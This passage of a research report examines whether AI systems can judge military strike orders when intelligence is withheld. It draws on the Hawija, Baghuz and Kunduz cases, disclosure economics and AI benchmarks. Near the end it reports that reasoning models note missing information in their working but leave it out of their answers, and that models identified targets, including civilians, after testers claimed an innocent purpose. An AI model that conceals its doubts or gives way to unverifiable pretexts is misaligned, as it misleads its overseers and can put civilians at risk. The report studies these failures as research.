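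The commission found no record of the Dutch using a red card during a strike, but they did turn down some targets earlier in the process. After consulting The Hague, they declined to attack a chlorine gas plant because the estimate predicted civilian deaths. In May 2015 they rejected another mission after extra video showed civilians near the target. Both refusals were based on visible signs of danger to civilians, whereas the reported Danish refusals were based on doubts about the quality of the information, which a pilot who has only a summary has little basis to raise.

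Nobody knows whether a Danish team would have refused the Hawija strike. The comparison between the two countries rests on one officer's testimony in one interview, and the commission doesn't say how many targets each country received or refused. The Dutch also got more of the difficult targets in towns, because they and the Americans were the only coalition members with the small precision bombs.

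Even a refusal might not have saved anyone, because a red card withdraws one country's aircraft but leaves the target on the list. The Americans had the same bombs and had probably passed the job to the Dutch only because their own aircraft were busy in Syria.

### A gap that the Dutch knew about

The commission reopened its inquiry in 2025, after the defence ministry found a video of the damage that it had earlier said had been overwritten. The addendum, Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), also draws on correspondence that the ministry had refused to hand over for the original inquiry.

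The papers show that Dutch military intelligence knew of the problem months before Hawija. In October 2014, as the campaign was starting, its director warned the head of the armed forces that Dutch staff at the coalition's headquarters could not see the underlying data. That same month, a Dutch officer in Qatar said he had to trust the damage calculations for a strike because he was not allowed to look at them. He therefore had to approve the expected-harm side of the proportionality test without checking it.

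The service proposed building a better intelligence position, which would take dozens of extra full-time posts, a few million euros, and nine months to a year to get the right people in place. Without new staff, it would have to take people from other missions. The cabinet had already told parliament how many troops it would send, and the proposal would have exceeded that number. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija concluded that the Dutch relied on trust when checking whether strikes were lawful, and could not judge their legitimacy independently.

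This makes it harder for the Netherlands to blame American secrecy alone. Although the Dutch did not set the Five Eyes rules, they chose to start the campaign without a lawyer or an analyst at the command centre, and the Danes had chosen differently. That difference could matter because the Netherlands' duty covers information "reasonably available" to it.

In a letter to parliament, Ruben Brekelmans (Minister van Defensie, 2026) called the deaths in Hawija terrible and unintended but said the Dutch government still considers the attack on a bomb factory there lawful. When the ministry first acknowledged the strike, it said the intelligence available to the Netherlands showed no civilians living near the target, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Government: Dutch Airstrike Killed Dozens of Civilians, ISIS Militants in 2015*. That may well be an accurate account of the intelligence the Dutch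 had, but civilians did live near the target, and the commission thought both the Dutch and the Americans should have known this.

The Dutch mostly did not learn how often their ally's intelligence was wrong. Knowing this might have made it reasonable to trust intelligence they could not see. Within hours of the strike, the Dutch detachment commander telephoned The Hague to say that civilians had probably died, but he left this out of his written after-action report. A separate inquiry cleared him because he had followed the usual practice of recording only established facts. It also found that only one of more than 500 such reports mentioned a suspicion of civilian casualties. The Americans finished their investigation in September 2015, and the Dutch received it in January 2016, after much pressing. Even the commission had to work from versions with some of the intelligence blacked out.

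The Dutch have since promised to put experts in the right posts and to strengthen their own intelligence. They also plan to agree terms on civilian harm with likely partners before joining a coalition, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out Further Reforms*. The article adds that countries outside the Five Eyes will probably keep depending on others for intelligence. Having a lawyer and an analyst present would make that dependence safer.

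### Baghuz: the lawyer who found out afterwards

The reviewers at Hawija at least knew a strike was coming, but the people who might have objected to the strike at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, learned of it when the bombs fell.

By 18 March 2019 the last ISIS fighters in Syria were holding out in a crowded camp beside the Euphrates, with large numbers of women and children. American jets dropped a 500-pound bomb on a group of people by the river, and then heavier bombs. Dave Philipps and Eric Schmitt reported in The New York Times in November 2021 that Task Force 9, a secret special operations unit, had called in the strike without telling the air command centre in Qatar, which had also handled Hawija. The unit treated the strike as self-defence on behalf of allied Syrian troops, which let it act quickly and skip the usual review.

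In their account, the task force officer who ordered the strike was watching standard-definition video from one drone and saw no civilians. A second drone was sending sharper video of the same ground to Qatar, where staff could see women and children. According to the newspaper's sources, the staff in Qatar did not know that the task force was about to attack, so they had no order to object to. The military said the task force did not know about the better drone.

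An Air Force lawyer in Qatar, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, ordered the units involved to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime. An early count put the dead at about 70. The Times reported that the military then delayed and played down the case for more than two years.

After the article appeared, the Pentagon ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett and published a summary in May 2022. Garrett found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. His review counted 52 enemy dead, one of them a child, and four dead civilians, a woman and three children. The review found that the commander had received confirmation that the area was clear of civilians, and had not caused the civilian deaths deliberately or through wanton disregard. It also faulted the military for slow and incomplete reporting.

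The two accounts differ most on who the dead were, which public evidence does not settle. They are easier to reconcile on the commander's decision, because he may have acted lawfully on what he knew while colleagues elsewhere had video that would have changed his mind. Some secret units have their own lawyers with full access, but a lawyer inside the task force would have been watching the task force's drone video, not the video those colleagues had.

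### Kunduz: the information was on a list

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Secrecy had little to do with the attack. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, had given its coordinates to the US military days earlier, and the building was on the no-strike list.

US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off more than an hour early to help troops under fire, without the normal briefing or the no-strike list. On the way, the aircraft's data link failed, so headquarters could not send the missing material. The crew's target was a nearby intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. After the aircraft moved off course to avoid a suspected missile, its targeting system pointed the crew to an empty field, and they settled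 on the closest large building that roughly matched the description.

There was one more chance to prevent the attack about a minute before firing, when the crew radioed headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's. MSF staff telephoned the military about twelve minutes into the attack, but the firing continued for many more minutes while officers tried to work out what was happening.

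The military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. Investigators found breaches of the law of armed conflict but said these were not war crimes, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. MSF rejected that reasoning and asked for an independent inquiry.

Everyone involved was entitled to see the information that would have saved the hospital. It was originally unclassified, since the charity had supplied it so that pilots would have it. More clearances would not have helped, but a simple program that checked each target against the list and sounded an alarm if it found a match might have.

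### When the legal argument is the secret

In other cases, officials have withheld the legal reasoning, so those who carry out the order learn that lawyers have approved it, but not why.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a court warrant. He also authorised other collection that stayed secret for years. The White House decided which Justice Department officials could know about the programme. In July 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies published an unclassified report on it. For the first year and a half, a single lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, assessed whether the programme was legal. His superior, Jay Bybee, did not have access to it and could not check his work.

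When other lawyers gained access in 2003, they found that Yoo's opinions had not accurately described some of what the NSA was doing and had left out important law on the limits of presidential power in wartime. In March 2004 the department's leaders refused to certify the programme, and several prepared to resign. Bush then changed it. The inspectors general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and said the lack of review had contributed to an analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed.

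Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, wrote in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that the NSA's own lawyers had not been allowed to see the Justice Department's legal analysis of their agency's work. They knew the facts far better than Yoo did, and if they had read his opinion, they could have pointed out where he described the programme wrongly. The mistake survived because secrecy kept anyone from comparing the legal argument with the facts.

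The American campaign against suspected drug boats raises the same difficulty, with deadlier consequences. It began in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025, later spread to the eastern Pacific, and had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. The administration relied on a classified opinion from the same Office of Legal Counsel. According to press reports, the opinion treats the United States as in an armed conflict with drug cartels and concludes that personnel who take part in the strikes would not face prosecution. In November 2025 some members of Congress could read the opinion in a secure room. NBC News reported that month that the senior lawyer at the command running the strikes had doubted their legality, and that officials in Washington had overruled him.

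A drone crew in this campaign can see a boat with people in it, but whether an order to kill them is lawful depends first on whether there is an armed conflict with the cartels, and only then on who is in the boat. Outside an armed conflict, killing people for suspected smuggling is generally murder, however accurate the intelligence about their cargo. Whether the conflict exists is a legal question, so a crew that cannot read the legal argument has to rely on its conclusion.

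A government has less reason to withhold legal reasoning than an informant's name. An opinion can contain secret facts, and a government may not want to show an enemy the limits it has set itself, but much of an argument about what counts as an armed conflict would still make sense with the secrets removed. Keeping the whole opinion classified also protects weak reasoning from criticism, as Yoo's opinions show. They don't establish whether the boat-strike opinion is equally weak.

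### Four gaps behind the same order

These cases involve four kinds of missing information, and a drone unit ordered to bomb target 417 could not tell which one it faced. The fact may be withheld, because the informant's report that the drones have left the workshop is in a compartment closed to the planners. The fact may be undelivered, because the agency released the report but a clerk filed it under target 471. The reasoning may be withheld, because the planners know the workshop is empty but have a secret legal opinion that they may bomb it anyway. Or nobody may have the fact, because the group moved its drones at night unnoticed.

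| What is missing | Clearest case | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Facts withheld | American intelligence that the Dutch could not read before Hawija | A reviewer with access and the skill to weigh it |
| Facts undelivered | The no-strike entry for the Kunduz hospital | An automatic check of the target against the list |
| Reasoning withheld | The legal opinions on the NSA programme | Review by lawyers who knew the facts |
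| Facts nobody had | The quantity of explosives at Hawija | More observation, or a decision to wait |

Hawija appears twice because two failures overlapped there. The Dutch could not see the file, and the file lacked the most important number. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) reports that Brekelmans visited the town in January 2026 and apologised for an error "based on inaccurate intelligence". "Incomplete" would be closer to what the commission found, and the difference affects the remedy, because better access would help a reviewer spot inaccurate or thin intelligence but can't supply a fact that nobody collected.

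An AI would probably help most when relevant facts exist but don't reach the reviewer. Comparing every target with every list is tedious, and tired people do it badly. Before the second pilot arrived in the spring of 2015, the only Dutch red card holder in Qatar averaged sixteen hours a day without a day off. An AI without access to the compartment would be no better able than he was to judge the intelligence withheld from it. Even with the whole file, an AI could still have missed the danger at Hawija unless it treated the lack of any estimate of the explosives as a reason to stop and ask.

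## How much can be inferred from the order alone?

The Dutch red card holders got the Hawija strike moved to midnight using only the planned time and what they knew about hot evenings. A capable AI could draw many more such inferences, and faster. But there is a limit to what any reader can infer from an order, and statisticians can state it exactly.

### Two workshops, one order

The drone unit receives the same words about target 417 whether the drones are still in the workshop or left on 6 May without the planners hearing. Any method that judges the order from those words alone must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A cleverer reader would do no better, because the planners did not know about the move and nothing they wrote could depend on it.

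If the planners did know, their wording might differ a little. They might describe the target more vaguely or leave out a line they usually include. Statisticians measure such differences with the *total variation distance*, or TV. It is the largest difference between the probability of any set of observations in the lawful case and the probability of the same set in the unlawful case. TV is 0 if every observation is equally likely in both cases, and 1 if no observation could come from both.

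Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* present the limit, known as Le Cam's lemma, as a guessing game. Someone tosses a fair coin and draws a sample from one distribution for heads and from another for tails. The player sees only the sample and guesses which distribution it came from. The lowest error rate that any player can achieve is

(1 − TV) / 2

A player who ignores the sample is wrong half the time, and looking at it can lower that rate by at most half of TV. With a TV of 0.2, the best possible player is still wrong 40% of the time. With a TV of 0, as in the two versions of target 417, every player is wrong half the time.

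Every guessing rule amounts to a list of observations that the player will call lawful. The player errs when a lawful case produces an observation off the list or an unlawful case produces one on it. If a fair coin decides whether the case is lawful, the error rate is therefore (1 − D)/2, where D is the probability that a lawful case produces an observation on the list minus the probability that an unlawful case does. The largest possible value of D is TV, so the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2.

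The best player chooses the case that makes the observation more likely. A capable AI may come closer to this than a tired officer, but it can't do better than the best player.

Real orders are not split evenly between lawful and unlawful, so the general formula weights each case by its share of all orders. For every possible observation, it multiplies the observation's probability in each case by that share and takes the smaller product, then adds up the results. Hasegawa (2026) gives this formula in *Thermodynamics of Classifiers*. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a lower bound on error "that no classifier can surpass" and shows that it can be very hard to compute, even when both distributions are fully known. Nobody knows these distributions for military orders, so the formula proves that a limit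 exists, but a commander can't use it to calculate that limit.

### Why a summary can't beat the file

In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell proved a related result about decisions. Suppose someone produces one signal from another by dropping detail or adding noise, without making any new observations. Blackwell's successors call the second signal a *garbling* of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that anyone who updates their beliefs correctly will do at least as well with the original signal as with the garbled one, for every decision, every starting belief and every way of counting losses.

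Staff wrote the order for target 417 from the planners' file without checking the workshop again, so the order contains no information about the workshop that isn't in the file. Someone who reads only the order therefore can't make better decisions about it, on average, than an equally capable person who reads the file.

"At least as well" allows for a tie. If an AI would carry out the order whatever the file contained, reading the file would not improve its decision. The theorem also does not rank many signals against each other. An informant's report and live video of the yard each contain something the other lacks, so which is more useful depends on the decision. The theorem also assumes an ideal reader who poses no risk of leaks, so it does not by itself justify opening the file to everyone.

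### A thousand orders

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 orders are unlawful. Two are unlawful on their face, like an order to shoot prisoners, and the AI catches both. The other eight are unlawful only because of facts that the orders omit. Among the 998 orders left, the chance that a given order is unlawful is 8 in 998, or about 0.8%, down from 1% before the AI read them.

In this example, some orders also arrive with a visible record that someone looked for civilians near the target. The record accompanies 95% of the lawful orders but only 40% of the eight unlawful ones. The counts below are averages, so they include fractions of an order.

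| | Lawful | Unlawful | Chance that an order in this row is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record present | 940.5 | 3.2 | 0.3% |
| Record missing | 49.5 | 4.8 | 9% |
| All 998 orders | 990 | 8 | 0.8% |

If the record is missing, the chance that the order is unlawful rises from 0.8% to about 9% (4.8 in 54.3). That is a good reason to ask a question, but it may not be enough to refuse, since about ten of every eleven orders without the record are still lawful. Whether to refuse also depends on how the harm of obeying an unlawful order compares with the harm of refusing a lawful one. If the record is present, the AI can be a little more confident that the order is lawful, but about three unlawful orders still get through.

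TV for this sign is 0.95 minus 0.40, or 0.55, so the best player in the coin-toss game would be wrong 22.5% of the time. With the realistic mix of orders, the lowest possible error rate is only 0.8%, which an AI achieves by approving all 998 orders, including the eight unlawful ones. Refusing every order without a record would lead to more mistakes, because it would block about 50 lawful orders to stop about five unlawful ones. An AI could therefore be right 99.2% of the time without detecting a single hidden violation, so high accuracy would be very little evidence that it can detect them.

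The record is therefore useless to an AI that can only approve or refuse and treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally bad. It becomes useful if the AI can also ask questions, because asking does much less harm than refusing.

The weakest number in the example is the eight unlawful orders. If only one of the 998 orders were unlawful, an order with a missing record would have a 1% chance of being unlawful, and if 80 were, the chance would be 51%. An AI can't learn the true figure from its own history, because an unlawful strike that nobody discovers is recorded as lawful. The Dutch did not receive the American investigation of Hawija until seven months after the strike, and an AI that worked out routes or fuel might never receive such a report.

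### What separates the two cases

Orders that are unlawful on their face are the easiest to recognise. The US *Law of War Manual*, as reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), gives two examples: orders to fire on shipwrecked people, and orders to kill defenceless people already under effective control. The manual also limits the duty to refuse where a subordinate "is not competent to evaluate" whether someone has broken the rule. A reader who has an order concerning a workshop, but no facts about the workshop, is in much the same position.

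The example of shipwrecked people became topical after the first American strike on a suspected drug boat. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* draws on press reports that two people survived the first attack and were clinging to the wreckage when the commander ordered a second, which killed them. A written order to hit the same boat again could look routine to a reader who had not seen video of two people in the water.

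The commander reportedly argued that the survivors could have called other traffickers to collect them and their cargo. Just Security replies that even in an armed conflict, shipwrecked people lose their protection only if they keep fighting, not because someone might rescue them. The White House confirmed the second strike and insisted it was lawful, according to PBS's *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike*. The same article quotes Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the Just Security piece, calling such a killing "clearly unlawful". If the reports are accurate, a crew or an AI watching the video would not have needed secret intelligence to see the problem.

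Knowing the law also helps a model judge an order from its text. In 1945 a British court tried the crew of a German submarine for killing survivors of the Greek ship *Peleus*. The court's legal adviser remarked that no sailor can carry a library of international law around, so the test had to be what was obvious to anyone. A language model has learned much of that law. It would know, as a young driver might not, that an order to paint a red cross on an ammunition truck is unlawful. A model can therefore recognize more orders as unlawful on their face than a soldier can. But it can't learn from the law the facts about a particular target, such as what is on the ground floor of a workshop.

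Contradictions within an order are also evidence. If the order for target 417 described an empty workshop but set the strike for 14:40 on a working day, an AI should notice that furniture makers would probably be inside. At Kunduz, the gunship's crew should have stopped when the coordinates given for a building led them to an empty field. Contradictions usually point to mistakes, which kill people just as crimes do. But an order as short as the one for target 417 has little room for contradictions.

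An AI's own sensors can supply facts the planners never had, such as wedding guests arriving next door, because a drone's video, unlike the order, is not a garbling of the file. But the video can't show what is inside a dark workshop, so it leaves the total variation distance (TV) for that question at or near 0.

Public information can fill some of the remaining gaps. At Minab, a recent satellite photograph or a school's web page might have raised doubts about the target. An AI could compare every set of coordinates with such material in seconds. But models on classified networks generally can't browse the internet, so staff would have to load maps and lists in advance and keep them current. Checking a grid reference on a public website could also reveal the next target to whoever runs the site.

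Missing paperwork is weaker evidence, but several gaps can add up. Suppose the order in the thousand-order example also lacked a lawyer's name, and that the name is missing from 10% of lawful orders and 40% of unlawful ones. An order missing both the name and the civilian record would have a 28% chance of being unlawful. This assumes the two omissions are independent, which they often wouldn't be. An officer in a hurry may skip both, in which case the second gap adds little evidence.

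An AI that handles many orders can also learn about the people who send them. Suppose a careful command attaches the civilian record to 95% of its orders and a careless one to 80%. With a single order, the best possible guess about which command sent it is wrong 42.5% of the time. With a hundred independent orders, it is wrong less than 1% of the time. The Carnegie Mellon notes show that errors shrink very quickly as samples accumulate if the distributions differ at all, but more samples don't help if the distributions are identical. The AI can use this method to decide which command to question more, but not to identify which of its orders are unlawful.

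### Cover stories

All these methods assume the visible information is true. Secret systems sometimes contain deliberate falsehoods, and computer scientists have worked out how to store them.

Sandhu and Jajodia's *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories* uses a database of starships as an example. A user without a secret clearance sees the *Enterprise*'s objective listed as exploration and its destination as Talos, while a user with the clearance sees spying and Rigel. *Polyinstantiation* means keeping several versions of what appears to be the same record.

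Databases can end up with such duplicates even when nobody wants to deceive anyone. Suppose the *Enterprise* exists only in a secret record, and an uncleared clerk tries to add a ship with that name. The database must either reject the entry, which reveals to the clerk that a secret ship exists, or accept it and hold two entries with the same name. Sandhu and Jajodia recommend preventing such clashes in advance, for instance by reserving some names for secret ships, and keeping false versions only where a cleared user has asked for one. Their earlier paper, *Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets* (1991), asks how a database could protect secrets honestly. Marking a field as withheld, the obvious method, shows everyone that there is something to hide.

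A downstream AI is in the clerk's position. It might look up target 417 and find "drone assembly, seen from the air, 8 May". Officials may have invented the aerial sighting to protect an informant who reported real drones there, in which case the strike would be lawful despite the lie. Or the workshop may be empty, and someone may want it destroyed for another reason. A good cover story reads like an ordinary entry, so it removes the differences that TV measures. Even if the AI detected a cover story, it would learn little about whether the strike was lawful, because officials use them for good reasons as well as bad.

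Cover stories also show the limits of Blackwell's result. Reading the entries never leaves a reader worse off on average if the reader knows how often they are false and discounts them accordingly. But a reader who takes every entry at face value can become more confident and less accurate. Nobody is likely to tell the AI how many entries are false, since that would weaken the cover stories.

### When silence counts against the sender

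A sender may be able to mislead without lying, just by leaving something out. Economists have studied this since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work showing that withholding information can backfire because the receiver may draw conclusions from the silence. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart on which one furnace has the lowest lifetime cost, and a sensible buyer who wonders what other charts he has.

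The same reasoning applies to strikes. Suppose planners can attach a verified estimate of civilian deaths to an order, and that estimates of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common. Every planner wants the reader to expect as few deaths as possible. If nobody attached an estimate, the reader would assume the average, which is 2. Planners with estimates of 0 or 1 would then gain by attaching them. The average among the remaining planners would rise to 3, so those with an estimate of 2 would attach theirs as well. That would raise the average to 3.5, and the planners with 3 would follow. Only planners with an estimate of 4 would still withhold it, so the reader could infer that a missing estimate means 4 deaths.

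Economists call this *unraveling*. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that it requires that disclosure cost nothing and that the reader know the sender has the information. If the sender might not have it, the reader may take silence for ignorance.

Secrecy breaks the first condition. Suppose the rules forbid half of the planners from attaching an estimate, whatever it is, and the reader can't tell which half. A missing estimate may then have an innocent explanation. Planners who are free to disclose still attach estimates of 0, 1 and 2, but those with estimates of 3 or 4 withhold them, because a reader who receives no estimate expects only about 2.4 deaths. Of every 100 orders, 70 arrive without an estimate, 50 because of the rule and 20 because the planner chose to withhold it. The reader can't tell the two groups apart, and the second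 contains all the worst strikes whose planners were free to disclose.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) provides a general model of this, in which only the sender knows the cost of disclosure. If that cost is always either zero or infinite, the model becomes the older one in which some senders have nothing to disclose. A secrecy rule works in much the same way, making the cost infinite for some files and zero for others. The paper's evidence comes from companies' earnings forecasts, so it supports the model's logic but does not show how often officers use classification as an excuse to withhold information.

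*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that when readers can choose only among a few actions, senders can hide some cases among others. This makes it harder for a downstream AI to infer what was withheld. Suppose an AI refuses only when it expects more than 2.5 deaths. If no planner attaches an estimate, it expects 2 and approves every order, so no planner has a reason to disclose, even without a secrecy rule.

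The other problem is that the AI may not know how much evidence exists. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a trader can hide bad years by pretending to have a shorter record. Similarly, a planner with eleven nights of video could give the AI only four quiet nights. The AI would see genuine evidence that someone had looked for civilians, but it could not know about the other seven nights.

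Subordinates may generally presume that an order is lawful, so by law they can usually treat silence about the intelligence as innocent. Economists would tell them to be suspicious, and more so when the sender could easily have disclosed something. Bertomeu and colleagues find that a moderate disclosure cost does not always prevent full disclosure, especially if very bad outcomes are common enough to make silence alarming. Secrecy rules often create a similarly moderate obstacle, because planners can ask the originating agency for permission or for a tearline. The planners of the strike on target 417 had time to get one line cleared for the drone unit, so their silence is stronger grounds for suspicion than silence about a target that appears suddenly.

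## What do current AI models do when the facts are missing?

A careful reader of the order for target 417 would notice and point out that it does not say what the workshop is used for. The reader would then ask whether the drones are still there and give little weight to assurances without evidence. Researchers have tested AI models on each of these steps, though mostly with maths problems and office work and only occasionally in military settings.

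### Models know the rules

Current models' main problem is probably not ignorance of the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both now old, scored highest, at 95.4%.

One of the questions describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. The model does not have to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive or find out how many civilians are at risk. A high score is therefore little evidence of how a model would handle an order that omits the expected civilian deaths.

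Models are also good at refusing requests that are unlawful on their face. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes how Mavi and colleagues tested eight models on 322 prompts with overt requests for help violating the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%. These prompts are much more like the order "Shoot the prisoners" than an order that gives a grid reference and a time.

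### Noticing the gap and saying so

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the broadest test of whether models admit that they lack information. It combines 20 sets of questions, some answerable and some not. An unanswerable one might ask how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight, which determines the dose. The researchers made others by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths problems. A model passed if it abstained, which meant saying it did not know, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

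Results for the 20 models varied from nearly perfect on one set to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Larger models did little better than small ones. The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models solved more of the answerable problems but abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing detail, and their working often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer.

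Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training is the cause, because it rewards definite, correct answers. If a model practises only on solvable problems, nothing teaches it to stop when a problem can't be solved.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. After some basic training on such questions, one Qwen model recognised in its working that information was missing in 77.8% of cases, but abstained in only 63.6%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), seven reasoning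 models tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing and they usually noticed early that it was.

An AI could therefore write in its reasoning that it can't tell what is inside the workshop, and then produce the flight plan without mentioning that doubt. An officer who saw only the plan wouldn't know about it.

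More specific training largely fixes this. Gu and colleagues trained models to state first whether a question was answerable, and to stop there if it wasn't. The models then abstained in nearly every case in which they had recognised a gap. But they had to recognise the gap first, which may be harder with military orders than with maths. A missing number makes a maths problem impossible to solve. If an operations officer asks an AI to turn target 417 into a flight plan, however, the AI can finish the task without the missing facts, because they affect only whether the strike is lawful, which the officer did not ask about.

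### Asking for the right fact

Models often fail to ask questions even when they can. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with important details removed and a tool for asking the user. Across 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came when the work was 43% to 50% complete.

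*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested newer models on using websites for simulated users, some of whom left out things they wanted. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant.

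Even a good question often did not help. When models asked about an omitted requirement on these information tasks, they then met it in only 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61% when the original request included the same requirements. In one task, the model sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed. An AI that asked the commander about target 417 could also get a wrong answer, because a commander who has not seen the 7 May report would say the drones are still there.

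On tasks that involved taking an action, models asked a question in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. When the user wanted a review, most of the questions were requests for confirmation. A military order is an instruction to go ahead, so it discourages questions. An armed force that wants its AI to ask them would do well to build a review step into the task.

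AI agents can also reach the right result by guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to identify an item that a user had referred to ambiguously. Reviewers examined 78 runs in which four models reached the right result. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two still fit the request. If an AI judging military orders had a similar record, its correct judgments would not show that it had checked the facts.

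As with abstention, training helps. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, about 84% of its decisions on whether to ask were correct, so it was not asking every time.

### When each model holds part of the file

Several AI systems may work on one strike, each with access to a different compartment of the intelligence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests whether such a group can combine what its members know. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks in which the facts every member has point to a wrong answer.

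In one task, four agents must choose where to send evacuees. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that a town and a city have shelter ready. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to the city, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town, or a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, which is still accessible by road. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

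Across 15 models, when the facts were divided among a group of agents, the group chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Human groups had the same difficulty in a smaller trial, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% of the time when they had all the facts.

Further experiments showed that the models could reason well once they had the facts, but that agents did not bring up the facts they held. On three of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3%. Telling them that they might hold different facts raised this to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. When the researchers made every agent post all its information in the first round, on a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Adding more agents made the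 results worse, and *Consilience* (2026) also warns that neither more agents nor more rounds of discussion guarantees better reasoning.

The most effective remedy was to reveal everything, which secrecy rules prohibit. In a milder procedure that worked nearly as well, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the favourite option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence and remaining doubts before voting. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% on the same 18 tasks this way. The agents still shared facts, so the procedure would need changes before it could work across compartments. But an agent that had read the 7 May report might be allowed to give a reason for doubt, such as "the target's status may have changed", without revealing the source.

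These scores probably overstate how well models would do with real military intelligence, because the agents in HiddenBench were free to disclose anything. Models that fail to mention a useful fact when they are free to share it are unlikely to do better when most of what they know is secret.

### Claims that a model cannot check

A downstream AI also has to decide how much to trust what its users tell it. The most relevant recent evidence comes from *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals AI asked models to find people and possible targets in drone and satellite images. It tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study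 finds* that about half identified targets at once, and almost all did so after the testers claimed an innocent purpose. Vals AI describes refusals as "uncommon", which would fit Terrill's figures if the more reluctant models refused only some requests.

The models could not verify the innocent purpose, but it still changed their behaviour. A downstream AI also can't check the claim that "the lawyers have approved this strike", which may have a similar effect, though the study did not test this. The two claims differ in an important way, because military lawyers do approve most strikes and the claim of approval is therefore usually true. An AI that ignored it completely would be discarding evidence, but the danger is that a model treats it as conclusive.

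In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Many also marked the school in Minab when given satellite images of the area. Most of the drone images were artificial, and Vals AI did not assess accuracy in a real weapons system or compliance with the law of armed conflict. The study is better evidence of the models' willingness to help than of their legal judgment.

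The models typically refused to make strike decisions themselves, but they readily supplied information that someone else could use to make one. This matters because a downstream AI is rarely given the whole decision to make. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) make the related criticism that AI companies' "red lines" concern extreme cases, such as fully autonomous weapons, and draw attention away from the tools that already help people select and validate targets.

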